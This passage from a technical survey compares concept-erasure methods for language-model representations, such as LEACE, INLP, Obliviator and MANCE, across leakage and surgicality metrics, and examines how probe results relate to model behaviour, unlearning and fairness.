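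Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, describe an argument for matching the probe to the model, so that the probe detects the information the model can use. Their extreme example of a powerful probe is a language model that learns to caption images from the vectors of a frozen image encoder. If such a model were retrained after every edit, it might learn to compensate for scrambling that would make a simpler classifier fail.

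Using a weak probe for the concept and a strong one for the controls would make almost any eraser look good, because the weak probe would miss leakage and the strong one would recover control information that the edit had made harder to read. Running the same set of probes on the concept and the controls avoids this bias.

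## Comparing erasers on leakage and surgicality together

A comparison of erasers needs to measure both leakage and surgicality, because leaving every vector unchanged is perfectly surgical and replacing every vector with a constant leaves no leakage. Researchers combine the two measurements in three main ways, and the choice of method can change which eraser ranks best on the same results.

### Curves, budgets and combined scores

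Most nonlinear erasers either work in steps or have a setting for their strength, so each of them produces a series of edits. Suppose two erasers produce four edits each, with these results in percentage points:

| Edit | Eraser A, leakage | Eraser A, control loss | Eraser B, leakage | Eraser B, control loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.5 | 12 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 9 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
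| 4 | 0 | 12 | 5 | 8 |

A trade-off curve plots every edit as a point, with leakage on one axis and control accuracy on the other. If one eraser's curve lies above the other's everywhere, that eraser is better for any purpose. Here the curves cross. Eraser B is better for a user who can accept losing at most 5 points on the control concept, but only A can bring leakage below 5 points.

A surgicality budget reduces each eraser's curve to one number, the lowest leakage among edits whose control loss stays within the budget. Eraser B has lower leakage with a budget of 1, 3 or 5 points, and eraser A has lower leakage with a budget of 10.

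How the erasers rank on a combined score depends on how it weights leakage against control loss. If we add the two and take each eraser's lowest sum, A wins with 8 against B's 10. If control loss counts double, B wins with 13.6 against A's 14. Employers and interpretability researchers may disagree about the right weighting.

Simai and colleagues choose among training runs by summing task accuracy minus concept accuracy over all points of a curve. Summing can also change the winner, as in the example, where B wins because A's weak first edit counts as much as its good third one.

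Using raw accuracies also makes the score depend on the majority baselines. A gender probe scores 99.4% on unedited BERT vectors from Bias in Bios. If a profession probe scores 80%, leaving the vectors unedited gives 80 − 99.4 = −19.4. Constant vectors give 30 − 53.7 = −23.7, because the probes can then only guess "professor" and "man". Doing nothing therefore scores higher than destroying everything, but only because of how common professors and men are in the data. A harmonic mean, like the reliability score for causal probing, penalizes such one-sided edits more.

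### Obliviator's trade-off curves

Akbari and colleagues, who presented Obliviator at NeurIPS 2025, criticize the habit of reporting only an eraser's final result. They measure leakage and task accuracy after every round of erasure and call the task accuracy lost along the way the cost of erasure.

Their experiment with skewed samples of tweets provides such curves in numbers. The table gives the sentiment accuracy that was left when race accuracy had fallen to each level:

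| Sample | Unedited | Race accuracy 75% | Race accuracy 65% | Race accuracy 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialects equally common in both sentiment classes | 75.4% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Dialects split 80% to 20% in opposite directions | 72.4% | 70.4% | 64.1% | 57.8% |

Erasure lowered performance by less than a point in the balanced sample. In the skewed sample, performance fell by 2 points in the first stage and by more than 6 points in each of the next two. Stopping the comparison at 75% race accuracy would have left out most of the difference between the two samples.

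The main experiments use BERT and vary whether the eraser receives task labels and whether BERT is first fine-tuned on the task, which makes the task information more prominent. With labels, Obliviator's objective rewards edited vectors that depend on the task label. Without them, it can only reward dependence on the original vectors, so task information competes with everything else those vectors encode.

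The competing erasers were INLP, KRaM, FaRM, kSAL and AdS. KRaM builds on FaRM. kSAL is a kernel method that removes directions in which vectors vary with the concept, and AdS uses adversarial training to fine-tune the language model itself. Obliviator reached the majority baseline on every dataset. The table gives the best competitor's remaining leakage, in points above that baseline.

| Dataset | Fine-tuned BERT, with task labels | Original BERT, without task labels |
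|---|---|---|
| DIAL-Mention | 12 | 12 |
| DIAL-Sentiment | 13 | 9 |
| Bias in Bios | 14 | 8 |

Obliviator also kept more task accuracy than its competitors at every level of leakage. Task labels helped it most on the tweets, where it erased race with minimal loss of sentiment or mention accuracy. Labels made less difference on the original BERT vectors for biographies. Akbari and colleagues suggest that a task with 28 classes accounts for more of what the vectors encode, so an eraser designed to preserve the vectors also preserves much of the information about profession. Labels mattered more towards the end of erasure, when the remaining gender information was more entangled with profession.

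Training on task labels also changes what the control measurement shows. If an eraser trains on profession labels, high profession accuracy shows that it can preserve an attribute it had labels for, but not that it leaves other attributes intact.

Erasing gender reduced profession accuracy by different amounts in different language models. GPT-2's curves resembled BERT's, and Llama-3.2-1B's were better both with and without profession labels. The best result came from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, where Obliviator, given profession labels, removed gender from the vectors with only a mild loss of profession accuracy. Some competing erasers were more erratic. FaRM and KRaM, for example, reduced profession accuracy to near chance on GPT-2.

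Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned and not necessarily a real-world link. Their results partly support this. Every model was given the same biographies, so differences in the trade-off must come from the vectors or from how well Obliviator worked on them. But the base-rate limit depends only on the labels, so some loss is unavoidable for every model once gender is removed. The DeepSeek vectors are also more than five times as long as BERT's, which may affect the trade-off independently of how capable the model is.

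Removing the last few points of leakage took the most computation. With profession labels and the original BERT, Obliviator needed 27 seconds to bring gender accuracy from 99.4% to 70%, but 488 seconds to bring it from 60% to the baseline. Stopping Obliviator early can therefore make it look much leakier than it would after a full run.

### MANCE within fixed budgets

Avitan and colleagues compare erasers within surgicality budgets of 1, 3, 5 and 10 points. They pair each of 13 language models with each of three text concepts, giving 39 settings, and choose each eraser's best step using the test data.

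If an eraser exceeds the budget at every step in a setting, its average excludes that setting. Coverage is the number of settings that remain. In the table, "18.3 (5 of 38)" means that the eraser stayed within budget in 38 settings, had a mean leakage of 18.3 points across them, and reached chance (within half a point of the baseline) in five. MANCE+ is MANCE++ without the step that deletes two further directions after LEACE.

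| Eraser | 1 point | 3 points | 5 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (5 of 38) | 18.6 (5 of 39) | 18.6 (5 of 39) | 18.6 (5 of 39) |
| INLP | 14.1 (7 of 38) | 13.8 (7 of 39) | 13.7 (8 of 39) | 13.6 (8 of 39) |
| IGBP | 9.5 (4 of 37) | 9.4 (4 of 38) | 9.4 (4 of 38) | 9.4 (4 of 38) |
| Obliviator | 4.3 (13 of 39) | 4.0 (13 of 39) | 4.0 (13 of 39) | 2.7 (17 of 39) |
| MANCE+ | 1.4 (23 of 38) | 1.0 (25 of 39) | 0.7 (29 of 39) | 0.6 (30 of 39) |
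| MANCE++ | 1.6 (19 of 33) | 0.0 (32 of 37) | 0.0 (34 of 38) | 0.0 (35 of 39) |

At budgets of 3 points or more, MANCE++ had the lowest mean and reached chance most often. At 1 point, MANCE+ did better on all three figures, so the extra deletion in MANCE++ seems to do more damage than that budget allows. Gender was the hardest concept to erase because its control is profession. MANCE++ reached chance for gender in only three of the 13 models at 1 point but in 12 at 5 points, while Obliviator reached it in none at either budget.

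MANCE can also run on vectors that another eraser has already edited. At the 1-point budget, this reduced mean absolute leakage from 19.1 to 1.5 points after LEACE, from 15.2 to 1.8 after INLP and from 11.5 to 1.6 after IGBP, without reducing coverage. These differences are far too large to come from the choice of steps. However, the scores measure leakage only to the small probe that Avitan and colleagues use.

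The 80 image settings use each of the 40 CelebA attributes twice, once with the least correlated controls and once with the most correlated. The table covers the tightest and the loosest budget.

| Eraser | Least correlated, 1 point | Least correlated, 10 points | Most correlated, 1 point | Most correlated, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 6.6 (15 of 39) | 6.4 (16 of 40) | 3.9 (11 of 20) | 6.4 (16 of 40) |
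| INLP | 5.5 (26 of 40) | 5.5 (26 of 40) | 5.8 (26 of 40) | 5.5 (26 of 40) |
| IGBP | 5.8 (10 of 36) | 5.3 (13 of 40) | 7.0 (13 of 40) | 5.3 (13 of 40) |
| Obliviator | 0.0 (15 of 15) | −0.4 (38 of 40) | 0.0 (2 of 2) | 0.0 (34 of 34) |
| MANCE++ | 0.7 (35 of 39) | 0.0 (40 of 40) | 0.5 (15 of 19) | 1.7 (36 of 40) |

With uncorrelated controls, MANCE++ does best at both budgets, but its advantage is less clear with correlated controls. At 10 points, MANCE++ reached chance for 36 attributes and Obliviator for 34, a small difference on test sets of 300 images. At 1 point, INLP reached chance for 26 attributes and MANCE++ for only 15. The MANCE++ average in that column looks better because it leaves out the 21 attributes for which MANCE++ had no edit within budget.

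### The version without the manifold constraint

Avitan and colleagues explain MANCE's results with the Manifold Constraint Hypothesis. They assume that natural vectors lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space. Edits that stay on this surface should then damage other concepts less than edits that leave it. MANCE estimates the surface around each vector from its nearest neighbors among the unedited vectors.

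To test the hypothesis, they used the variant of MANCE++ that can move vectors in any direction, which they call AmbCE++. On the text settings its results were:

| Budget | AmbCE++ | MANCE++ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5.7 (7 of 20) | 1.6 (19 of 33) |
| 3 points | 9.8 (11 of 30) | 0.0 (32 of 37) |
| 5 points | 10.0 (11 of 32) | 0.0 (34 of 38) |
| 10 points | 9.8 (12 of 33) | 0.0 (35 of 39) |

AmbCE++ leaked more than MANCE++ and stayed within budget less often. But on images with uncorrelated controls, it reached chance for 36 of 40 attributes at the 10-point budget, compared with all 40 for MANCE++. The constraint mattered most when controls were correlated or budgets were tight, as the hypothesis predicts.

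But AmbCE++ may also have moved the vectors farther, because it uses a single step coefficient. A version that kept MANCE++'s individual limits on distance and dropped only the restriction on direction would be a better test.

### How coverage distorts averages

LEACE's results on images show the problem most clearly. LEACE produces a single edit, so its vectors are the same at every budget. Yet a looser budget seems to make LEACE worse: with correlated controls, its mean leakage rises from 3.9 points at the 1-point budget to 6.2 at the 3-point budget and 6.4 at the 5-point budget.

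The increase comes entirely from which attributes are included. LEACE stays within a 1-point budget for 20 attributes and a 3-point budget for 37, and the 17 added attributes have a mean leakage of about 8.9 points. LEACE tends to erase an attribute well when it can edit that attribute without hurting the controls, so scoring an eraser only where it stays within budget tests it on easier cases.

Coverage also depends on how small an eraser's first step is. INLP deletes one direction per round, so its first edit rarely does much damage and almost always falls within budget, even if most of the leakage remains. Obliviator passes every vector through a newly trained encoder in its first round. With only 1,200 training images, this may lower the control scores by more than a point, which could explain why Obliviator covered just two attributes in the hardest column.

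Avitan and colleagues recognize the problem and advise reading leakage and coverage together, but they publish two different coverage figures for Obliviator on text. The main results give 13 of 39 at the 1-point budget, which by their definition means that all 39 settings were within budget and 13 were at chance. A separate table, on running MANCE after other erasers, gives a coverage of 13 and a mean leakage of 0.0. There they comment that Obliviator's apparent strength is an artifact of the few settings it reaches.

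Coverage can't be both 39 and 13. If the 13 covered settings were all within half a point of the baseline, their mean could not be the 4.3 points reported in the main results. The results for individual settings also favor 39, because they include Obliviator edits for gender that are within the 1-point budget but still leak, for example by 24.6 points in Mistral-7B. The 13 in the second table is therefore probably the number of settings at chance, mislabeled as coverage.

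This explanation doesn't account for every discrepancy. At the 10-point budget, the second table has 19 and the main results have 17 at chance. Avitan and colleagues also write that Obliviator exceeded the 1-point budget in two of the 13 safety settings, which is impossible if it covered all 39. INLP and IGBP also have slightly different coverage in the two tables, so the tables may come from different runs.

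If 39 is correct, Obliviator's weakness on text is the opposite of the one described, because it stayed within budget everywhere but left a lot of gender information behind. MANCE would then also have had information to remove after Obliviator, and the published 0.0 doesn't show how well that would work.

The corrected coverage also affects the comparison with MANCE++. In the Mistral-7B gender setting, MANCE++ had no edit within the 1-point budget, so its average excludes that setting. Obliviator did have one, and the 24.6 points it scored there made its average worse.

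A simple rule would remove this distortion. Doing nothing is within every budget, so an eraser without an acceptable edit can fall back on the unedited vectors, and the average can include their full leakage. The three text concepts have baselines of at least 51%, so that leakage is at most 49 points. This gives an upper limit for MANCE++ over all 39 settings:

| Budget | Obliviator | MANCE++, covered settings only | MANCE++, upper limit for all settings |
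|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 4.3 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 3 points | 4.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| 5 points | 4.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| 10 points | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At budgets of 3 points or more, MANCE++ has lower mean leakage than Obliviator, whatever the leakage in the missing settings. At a budget of 1 point, Obliviator has the lower mean if the unedited vectors in the six missing settings leak more than about 19 points on average. This is likely, since the Mistral-7B vectors leaked 31.2 points of gender even after LEACE. MANCE+ is missing only one setting at this budget, so its mean leakage is at most 2.6 points, which is lower than Obliviator's in any case.

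### The conditional autoencoder against Obliviator

Simai and colleagues compare erasers at roughly equal leakage. They train their conditional autoencoder several times with different penalties for dependence on the concept, and each trained model gives one point on a curve. They then compare the erasers' profession accuracy at about the same gender accuracy. Their autoencoder never uses profession labels.

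On BERT vectors, at a gender accuracy of about 56%, the autoencoder kept about 74% profession accuracy. Obliviator kept about 56% without profession labels and 61% with them. The advantage held for three other models:

| Vectors | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, autoencoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator's variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56% and 61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56% to 65% |
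| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50% to 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 63% | 81% | 66% to 74% |

The Llama comparison is about partial erasure, since a probe there still beats the majority baseline by about 9 points. On the DIAL-Mention tweets, the autoencoder matched the version of Obliviator that uses task labels, and on the DIAL-Sentiment tweets it did better at low leakage.

The 13-point gap on BERT is too large to come from sampling error or a lucky seed, but it may depend on how Simai and colleagues ran Obliviator. They used up to 15 rounds, and their timing runs used batches of 16,384 examples. Akbari and colleagues found that training on all the data at once worked consistently better, and their timings suggest that removing gender from BERT completely takes 100 or more short rounds. Obliviator is meant to change the vectors gradually, so fewer and longer rounds could reduce profession accuracy more.

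The DeepSeek figures give some reason for suspicion. Akbari and colleagues found that Obliviator without labels preserved profession better on DeepSeek than on BERT. Simai and colleagues report a lowest figure for Obliviator of about 50% on DeepSeek, compared with 56% on BERT. If the DeepSeek figure comes from the variant without labels, as the BERT figure does, the two papers disagree about the same eraser on the same dataset.

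### Three protocols side by side

All three papers claim the best results so far, and all three include gender in Bias in Bios. Their measurements differ in almost every other respect:

| | Akbari and colleagues | Avitan and colleagues | Simai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data size | Dataset splits taken from earlier papers | 12,000 texts or 1,800 images per setting | The same benchmarks as Akbari and colleagues, in training batches of 16,384 |
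| Layer | Final layer for BERT, average over tokens for larger models | Middle layer of language models, final image vector of CLIP | As in Akbari and colleagues |
| Leakage probe | Highest of three neural networks and seven support vector machines | One small network, trained for at most 200 steps | Highest of three runs of a network with five hidden layers |
| Control | Profession, sentiment or mention | Profession, helpfulness, answer preference, or five image attributes | Profession, sentiment or mention |
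| Control labels used by the paper's own eraser | In some set-ups | No | No |
| Selection rule | Lowest curve of several runs | Step closest to the baseline within each budget, chosen on test data | Best of five seeds by combined score |

Simai and colleagues write that they follow Obliviator's protocol, but they report the best seed for every method, while Akbari and colleagues report their worst run. The two papers also use different probes. On BERT vectors, the ten probes of Akbari and colleagues found more leakage than networks with five hidden layers did. A method with 56% gender accuracy under the newer protocol could therefore score higher under the older one.

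Some findings hold up despite these differences. On text, INLP does worse than the eraser each paper proposes. LEACE leaves a lot of nonlinear information, and although only Avitan and colleagues tested this here, the finding is safe because a stronger probe could only find more. Even in their protocol, Obliviator leaves less leakage on text than INLP, at 4.3 points against 14.1 with nearly the same coverage, and they had no reason to favor Obliviator. Each of the three papers also found that concepts correlated with the control are harder to remove without damaging other information, or that the amount of damage varies with the model.

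We cannot rank the newest erasers as reliably. MANCE++ and the conditional autoencoder each beat Obliviator in their own paper, but neither paper tests the other's method. We also cannot rank them by how far each one beat Obliviator, because Obliviator's results vary so much between papers. In one paper, it stays within a point of the original profession accuracy but leaves gender information in the vectors. In another, it removes most of the gender signal from BERT vectors, but its profession accuracy is 13 to 18 points lower than a rival's.

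The MANCE++ results on gender are hard to compare with those in the other two papers because the protocols differ. At the 5-point budget, MANCE++ brought gender accuracy to the majority baseline in the average model and lost only 1.4 points of profession accuracy. This would mean that gender can be erased from biographies with almost no loss, whereas the curves in the other two papers show a clear loss on most models. MANCE++ may be a better eraser, and the middle layers of larger models may be easier to edit. But a small probe with 7,200 training examples may also have missed gender information that ten stronger probes with more data would detect. "State of the art" in each paper therefore means the best result for one combination of data, layer, probe and selection rule. Running the ten probes on the output of both MANCE++ and the autoencoder, with the same split and all choices made on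 validation data, would allow a direct comparison.

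## What a leakage score says about the edited model's behaviour

All the scores compared so far come from probes. To learn whether an edit changes what a model does, researchers must put the edited vectors back into the model, run its remaining layers and look at the output. The result can differ from the leakage score in either direction, because those layers may ignore information that a probe finds or use information that a probe misses.

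### What the model ignores and what the probe misses

A probe could read gender every time from the vector that enters a language model's last layer, even if the model's next word never depended on it. The last layer uses this vector to give every word in the vocabulary a score, then turns the scores into probabilities that depend only on the differences between them. Suppose one direction in the vector encodes gender, and moving along it adds 5 to every word's score. Three words with scores of 2, 1 and 0 then have scores of 7, 6 and 5, and their probabilities stay the same.

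Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove a general version of this:

information about a fact in the next word ≤ ε² × variance.

Here ε is the most that a unit step along the direction changes any word's score, after subtracting the shift common to all words. The variance describes how far the fact moves the vector along that direction. The information in the vector itself doesn't depend on ε, so it can be large even if ε is zero. The proof assumes that the fact affects the vector only along this direction.

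A low leakage score doesn't show that the edited model can no longer use the concept. Later layers can use nonlinear traces of it that a linear probe misses. They also receive the vectors of all the other words in the text, whereas a probe usually gets one vector.

### Removing a property and watching the predictions

*Amnesic Probing*, which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues first released in 2020, compares the information a probe can extract from a model with the information the model uses. They used INLP to remove six linguistic properties from BERT's last-layer vectors, passed the edited vectors to the word-prediction layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Without an edit, its accuracy was 94%, because the input included the words it had to predict.

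| Property | Directions deleted, out of 768 | Majority baseline | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after random deletions | Word accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label (grammatical role) | 738 | 11.4% | 76.0% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 13.2% | 89.5% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 31.8% | 92.3% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
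| Named-entity type | 133 | 86.1% | 93.5% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 59.3% | 85.1% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 58.5% | 83.1% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

The probe's accuracy at predicting phrase starts was 26 points above the majority baseline, but removing that information didn't reduce word-prediction accuracy. For named-entity types (such as person or place), the probe was only 7 points above its baseline, yet removal reduced word-prediction accuracy by 11 points.

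Elazar and colleagues report almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal across the six properties (absolute rank correlation below 0.1). But raw accuracy is a poor measure of how extractable a property is when the baselines range from 11% to 86%. Subtracting each baseline first raises the rank correlation to 0.77. Six properties are too few to trust either figure, so the contrast between phrase starts and entity types is better evidence.

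The result for dependency labels is also weak, since deleting 738 random directions did nearly as much damage. The 12-class part-of-speech result is much stronger. The researchers also attached the true part of speech to each edited vector and retrained the output layer. Accuracy rose to 97.3%, about what the same kind of retraining achieves on unedited vectors, so the missing part-of-speech information can account for the damage.

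An average can hide differences in how removing a concept affects each type of word. In a second experiment, BERT had to guess hidden words from their context. Removing part-of-speech information lowered its accuracy on conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. BERT often replaced function words with content words, for example "and" with "rotate".

"Unused" here applies only to the edited layer. When words were hidden, removing phrase ends from the last layer lowered performance by about 1 point more than random deletions did, and the effect was largest at layer 6. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in its middle layers and retain them in later layers without using them.

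The choice of eraser also affects the result. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment with visible words, editing one layer at a time. INLP deleted 360 directions and had its largest effect at layer 6. LEACE deleted 17, changed little before layer 8 and had its largest effect at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect at layer 11, using INLP, but they subtracted the effect of deleting the same number of random directions. The repeat's random control deleted only 18 directions, which may explain why the two INLP results differ.

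### How later layers recover a concept

Information removed at one layer may return in later layers. A transformer, the kind of network behind BERT and most current language models, keeps a separate vector for each token, and its attention layers copy information between these vectors. If an eraser removes gender only from the vector for "nurse" in "She works as a nurse", the next layer can copy gender back from "She". Transformers also have residual connections, which carry vectors around each layer, so an edit to a layer's input alone leaves the copy on the residual connection unchanged.

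Later layers can recover a removed concept even when the edit covers all the ordinary words. Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech, labelled with 12 classes, from one BERT layer and trained new probes on every later layer. When the words were visible and the edit was in one of the first seven layers, these probes scored only 6 to 13 points below their usual accuracy. After edits in the second half of the network, accuracy fell by 17 to 46 points.

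Recovery from early edits was much worse when words were hidden. After an edit at layer 2, later probes reached only 33% to 42%, close to the majority baseline of 32%. Elazar and colleagues leave the cause open. A plausible explanation is that a visible word's identity often determines its part of speech, so later layers can recover the part of speech from what INLP left behind, while for a hidden word only the context is available.

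### Erasing at every layer

Belrose and colleagues try to prevent recovery by "concept scrubbing", which applies LEACE at every layer:

1. Fit LEACE to the vectors entering the first layer and edit them.
2. Run the first layer on the edited vectors.
3. Fit a new LEACE edit to the result and apply it.
4. Continue in this way to the last layer.

Each edit changes the vectors that later layers produce. Fitting all the edits on the unedited model would be simpler, but the later edits might not fit the changed vectors.

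They scrubbed part of speech from seven language models, using labels from an automatic tagger, and measured the loss on about 4 million tokens of text. The table gives the loss in bits per byte, where lower is better. SAL is another linear eraser, which makes larger changes than LEACE does. The last column shows the loss from predicting tokens by their frequency alone.

| Model | Unedited | Random deletions | LEACE | SAL | Frequency only |
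|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Scrubbing with LEACE raised LLaMA 7B's loss by 1.04 bits per byte, which roughly halves the probability the model typically assigns to each byte. Random deletions barely raised the loss. Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information, and that they would have overestimated this reliance if they had used only SAL.

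LEACE may overestimate how much the models use part of speech as well. Three of the four scrubbed Pythia models did worse than the frequency baseline. A model that lacked only part-of-speech information could still have learned to guess by frequency, so part of the loss probably comes from feeding the layers vectors unlike any they were trained on. The result is convincing evidence that the models use part of speech, but its size is not a clean measure of how much.

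Scrubbing removes only linear information, so later layers, which are nonlinear, could still use what remains. Belrose and colleagues cite evidence that networks often encode features linearly, which would make this less of a problem. They also call for tests on narrower concepts that measure behaviour to confirm that scrubbing has the expected effect.

### Where to put the probes

A probe at the edited layer tests the edit, but to test whether the concept comes back, researchers need to train new probes at every later layer and on all the token positions that the model's answer can draw on. If the concern is one decision, such as the profession a classifier assigns, the vectors that enter the decision layer matter most.

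Later probes can also show that an edit failed. If an eraser has edited every vector that reaches the later layers, a later probe that finds the concept proves that the edited vectors still contained it, either in a form the first probe couldn't use or spread across several tokens. The layers between the edit and the later probe in effect act as part of a more powerful probe.

### Facts left in models that seem to have forgotten them

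Probing only at the output can miss information in the middle of a network. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested this on models after unlearning, further training meant to make a model forget certain facts. They trained a decoder on each layer's hidden vectors to write out the supposedly forgotten answers, whereas researchers usually judge unlearning by the model's own answers.

Each decoder starts as a copy of the model's own output layer. It trains on 80% of the forgotten material, with the rest of the model frozen, and the researchers score its answers on the other 20%. They used three benchmarks:

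- **TOFU:** 400 question-answer pairs about 20 invented authors.
- **MUSE-News:** 100 news articles to continue word for word, and 100 questions about news.
- **WMDP-Bio:** questions about dangerous biology, rewritten so that they need a written answer.

On TOFU, almost all the unlearned models leaked more from their hidden vectors than from their answers. On the news articles, three unlearning methods (NPO, SURE and SAM) reduced word-for-word overlap in the output from 56.3 to at most 0.3, but the decoders still recovered substantial passages at several layers. On one news question, a model trained with NPO gave 2004 as the year of a party, while a decoder three layers before the end gave the correct year, 2005.

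On WMDP-Bio, the ranking of methods depended on the test. The model unlearned with RMU, a method that alters hidden vectors directly, answered 31.2% of the original multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 42.5% for NPO. RMU seemed to have removed more by this measure, as it had in earlier tests with linear probes on its hidden layers. But when a decoder wrote the answers, RMU leaked more than NPO.

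Reisizadeh and colleagues point out that a model can fail a multiple-choice test if unlearning only scrambles the ranking of a few options at one position, and that the answer may remain readable from the model's vectors. Their claim that their own test is strictly stronger than a multiple-choice test goes too far, because a multiple-choice test includes the correct answer among the options, and a model may recognize an answer that no decoder could produce from its vectors.

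### Could the decoder supply the answers?

A trained decoder could learn some of the facts from its training pairs. LLaMA2-7B's output layer has about 130 million weights, enough to memorize a great deal about 80 articles. The held-out split prevents the decoder from repeating memorized answers, but related facts can still help. TOFU has 20 questions per author, and the paper describes a split by question-answer pairs, not by authors. If the training pairs reveal that an author writes crime novels, the decoder can use that to answer a held-out question about one of the author's books.

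The obvious control is to train the same decoder on a model that never learned the facts. The authors described in TOFU are fictional, so the language model from before it was trained on TOFU could serve as this control. Any accuracy above the control's would have to come from the unlearned model's vectors. Reisizadeh and colleagues don't describe such a control, so the amount of leakage they found is uncertain. Their comparisons between unlearning methods are somewhat more reliable, because the training pairs help every decoder equally.

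Their relearning test shows that such help can have a large effect. They trained each unlearned model for 75 steps on a small part of the forgotten material, then measured its word-for-word overlap with the news articles again. For SimNPO, the score rose from 13.9 to 78.9, well above the 56.3 the model scored before unlearning, so the extra training must have taught the model some of the text as well as restoring any it had lost.

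The same test gives some evidence that hidden leakage matters for later behaviour. The paper's own unlearning method, PARS, trains the model against decoders at several layers. After relearning, its score was 35% lower than SAM's (26.8 compared with 41.3), although the paper's text gives the reduction as 61%.

### Leakage and unequal predictions

Removing gender from a model's vectors can make its predictions fairer. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) reports that changing the gender bias in a small language model's input vectors also changed its bias on later tasks. But predictions can also become fairer while the vectors still reveal gender.

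In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) trained the language model RoBERTa to predict professions from Bias in Bios. They altered the training data in three ways. Scrubbing deletes names and words such as "she". Subsampling drops examples, and oversampling repeats them, until each profession has equal numbers of men and women.

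They used compression, the description-length score, to measure how easily a probe could extract gender. A higher score means gender is easier to extract. To measure bias, they calculated the gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognized each profession correctly, then correlated that gap with the profession's share of women. They then retrained the classification layer and measured the bias again.

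| Training data | Compression of gender | Bias | Bias after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling more than halved the bias but barely changed how easily gender could be extracted, and retraining a single layer brought most of the bias back. Orgad and colleagues call such debiasing superficial and recommend measuring extractability to detect superficial debiasing before a model is deployed.

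Low extractability did not guarantee fair predictions, however. Scrubbing made gender hardest to extract, but the correlation stayed at 0.70. Some other bias measures did improve. Compression scores also have to be compared with a baseline. A RoBERTa model with random weights scored 5.61, higher than the model trained on the original data, because words such as "she" leave traces in the vectors even in an untrained network. In a second task, identifying whom a pronoun refers to, extractability and bias were much more closely related.

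Bias also returned after LEACE. On BERT vectors of the same biographies, the typical gap between men and women in correct classification fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after the edit, but rose to 0.158 when Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier on the edited vectors. This is consistent with the LEACE theorem, which guarantees that a linear classifier's average scores are equal for men and women overall, but not within a profession such as nursing.

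Akbari and colleagues measured fairness before and after applying Obliviator. Their parity gap is the difference between the two groups in how often a classifier assigns a class, averaged over classes. Their recognition gap compares how often the classifier is right between the two groups within each class.

| Data and vectors | Parity gap before | Parity gap after | Recognition gap before | Recognition gap after |
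|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios, BERT | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.157 | 0.046 |
| Bias in Bios, DeepSeek | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.152 | 0.066 |
| DIAL-Mention | 0.219 | 0.006 | 0.211 | 0.042 |

If the edited vectors were independent of the removed concept (gender in the biographies, race in the tweets), the parity gap would be zero apart from sampling error. The gap is nearly zero on DIAL-Mention. On the biographies, the remaining gap is 0.015, averaged over 28 professions. If that average weights all professions equally, the differences add up to 0.41, and someone who saw only the assigned profession could guess gender with a balanced accuracy of about 60%. Either Akbari and colleagues measured fairness before the erasure was complete, or the profession classifier's output contained gender information that their gender probes did not detect.

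For a task with two classes, leakage puts a ceiling on the parity gap:

parity gap ≤ 2 × balanced accuracy of the best possible concept probe − 1.

Leakage puts a ceiling on the gap because anyone can use the classifier's answers as guesses about the concept. Below this ceiling, the gap can rise or fall as leakage falls. In the most skewed sample of tweets that Akbari and colleagues tested, the gap fell from 0.229 to 0.020 as race accuracy went from 75% to 65%, then rose to 0.067 at 55%, where the ceiling is about 0.10. An eraser that leaves less leakage can therefore produce less equal predictions.

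### Vectors that no longer fit the model

Obliviator's output can't go through these behavioural tests, because it keeps only as many numbers as the refinement step selects. At one stage of erasing gender from BERT vectors fine-tuned on professions, each biography had three numbers left, while BERT's layers take vectors of 768. A probe could still predict profession from those three numbers with about 85% accuracy.

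This matters if researchers want to know whether the original model used gender, but not if they plan to train a new profession classifier on the edited vectors, since they can test that classifier directly. They could train a decoder to turn the three numbers back into 768, but three numbers are unlikely to hold everything BERT needs to predict words. A drop in word accuracy would then be weak evidence that BERT had used gender.

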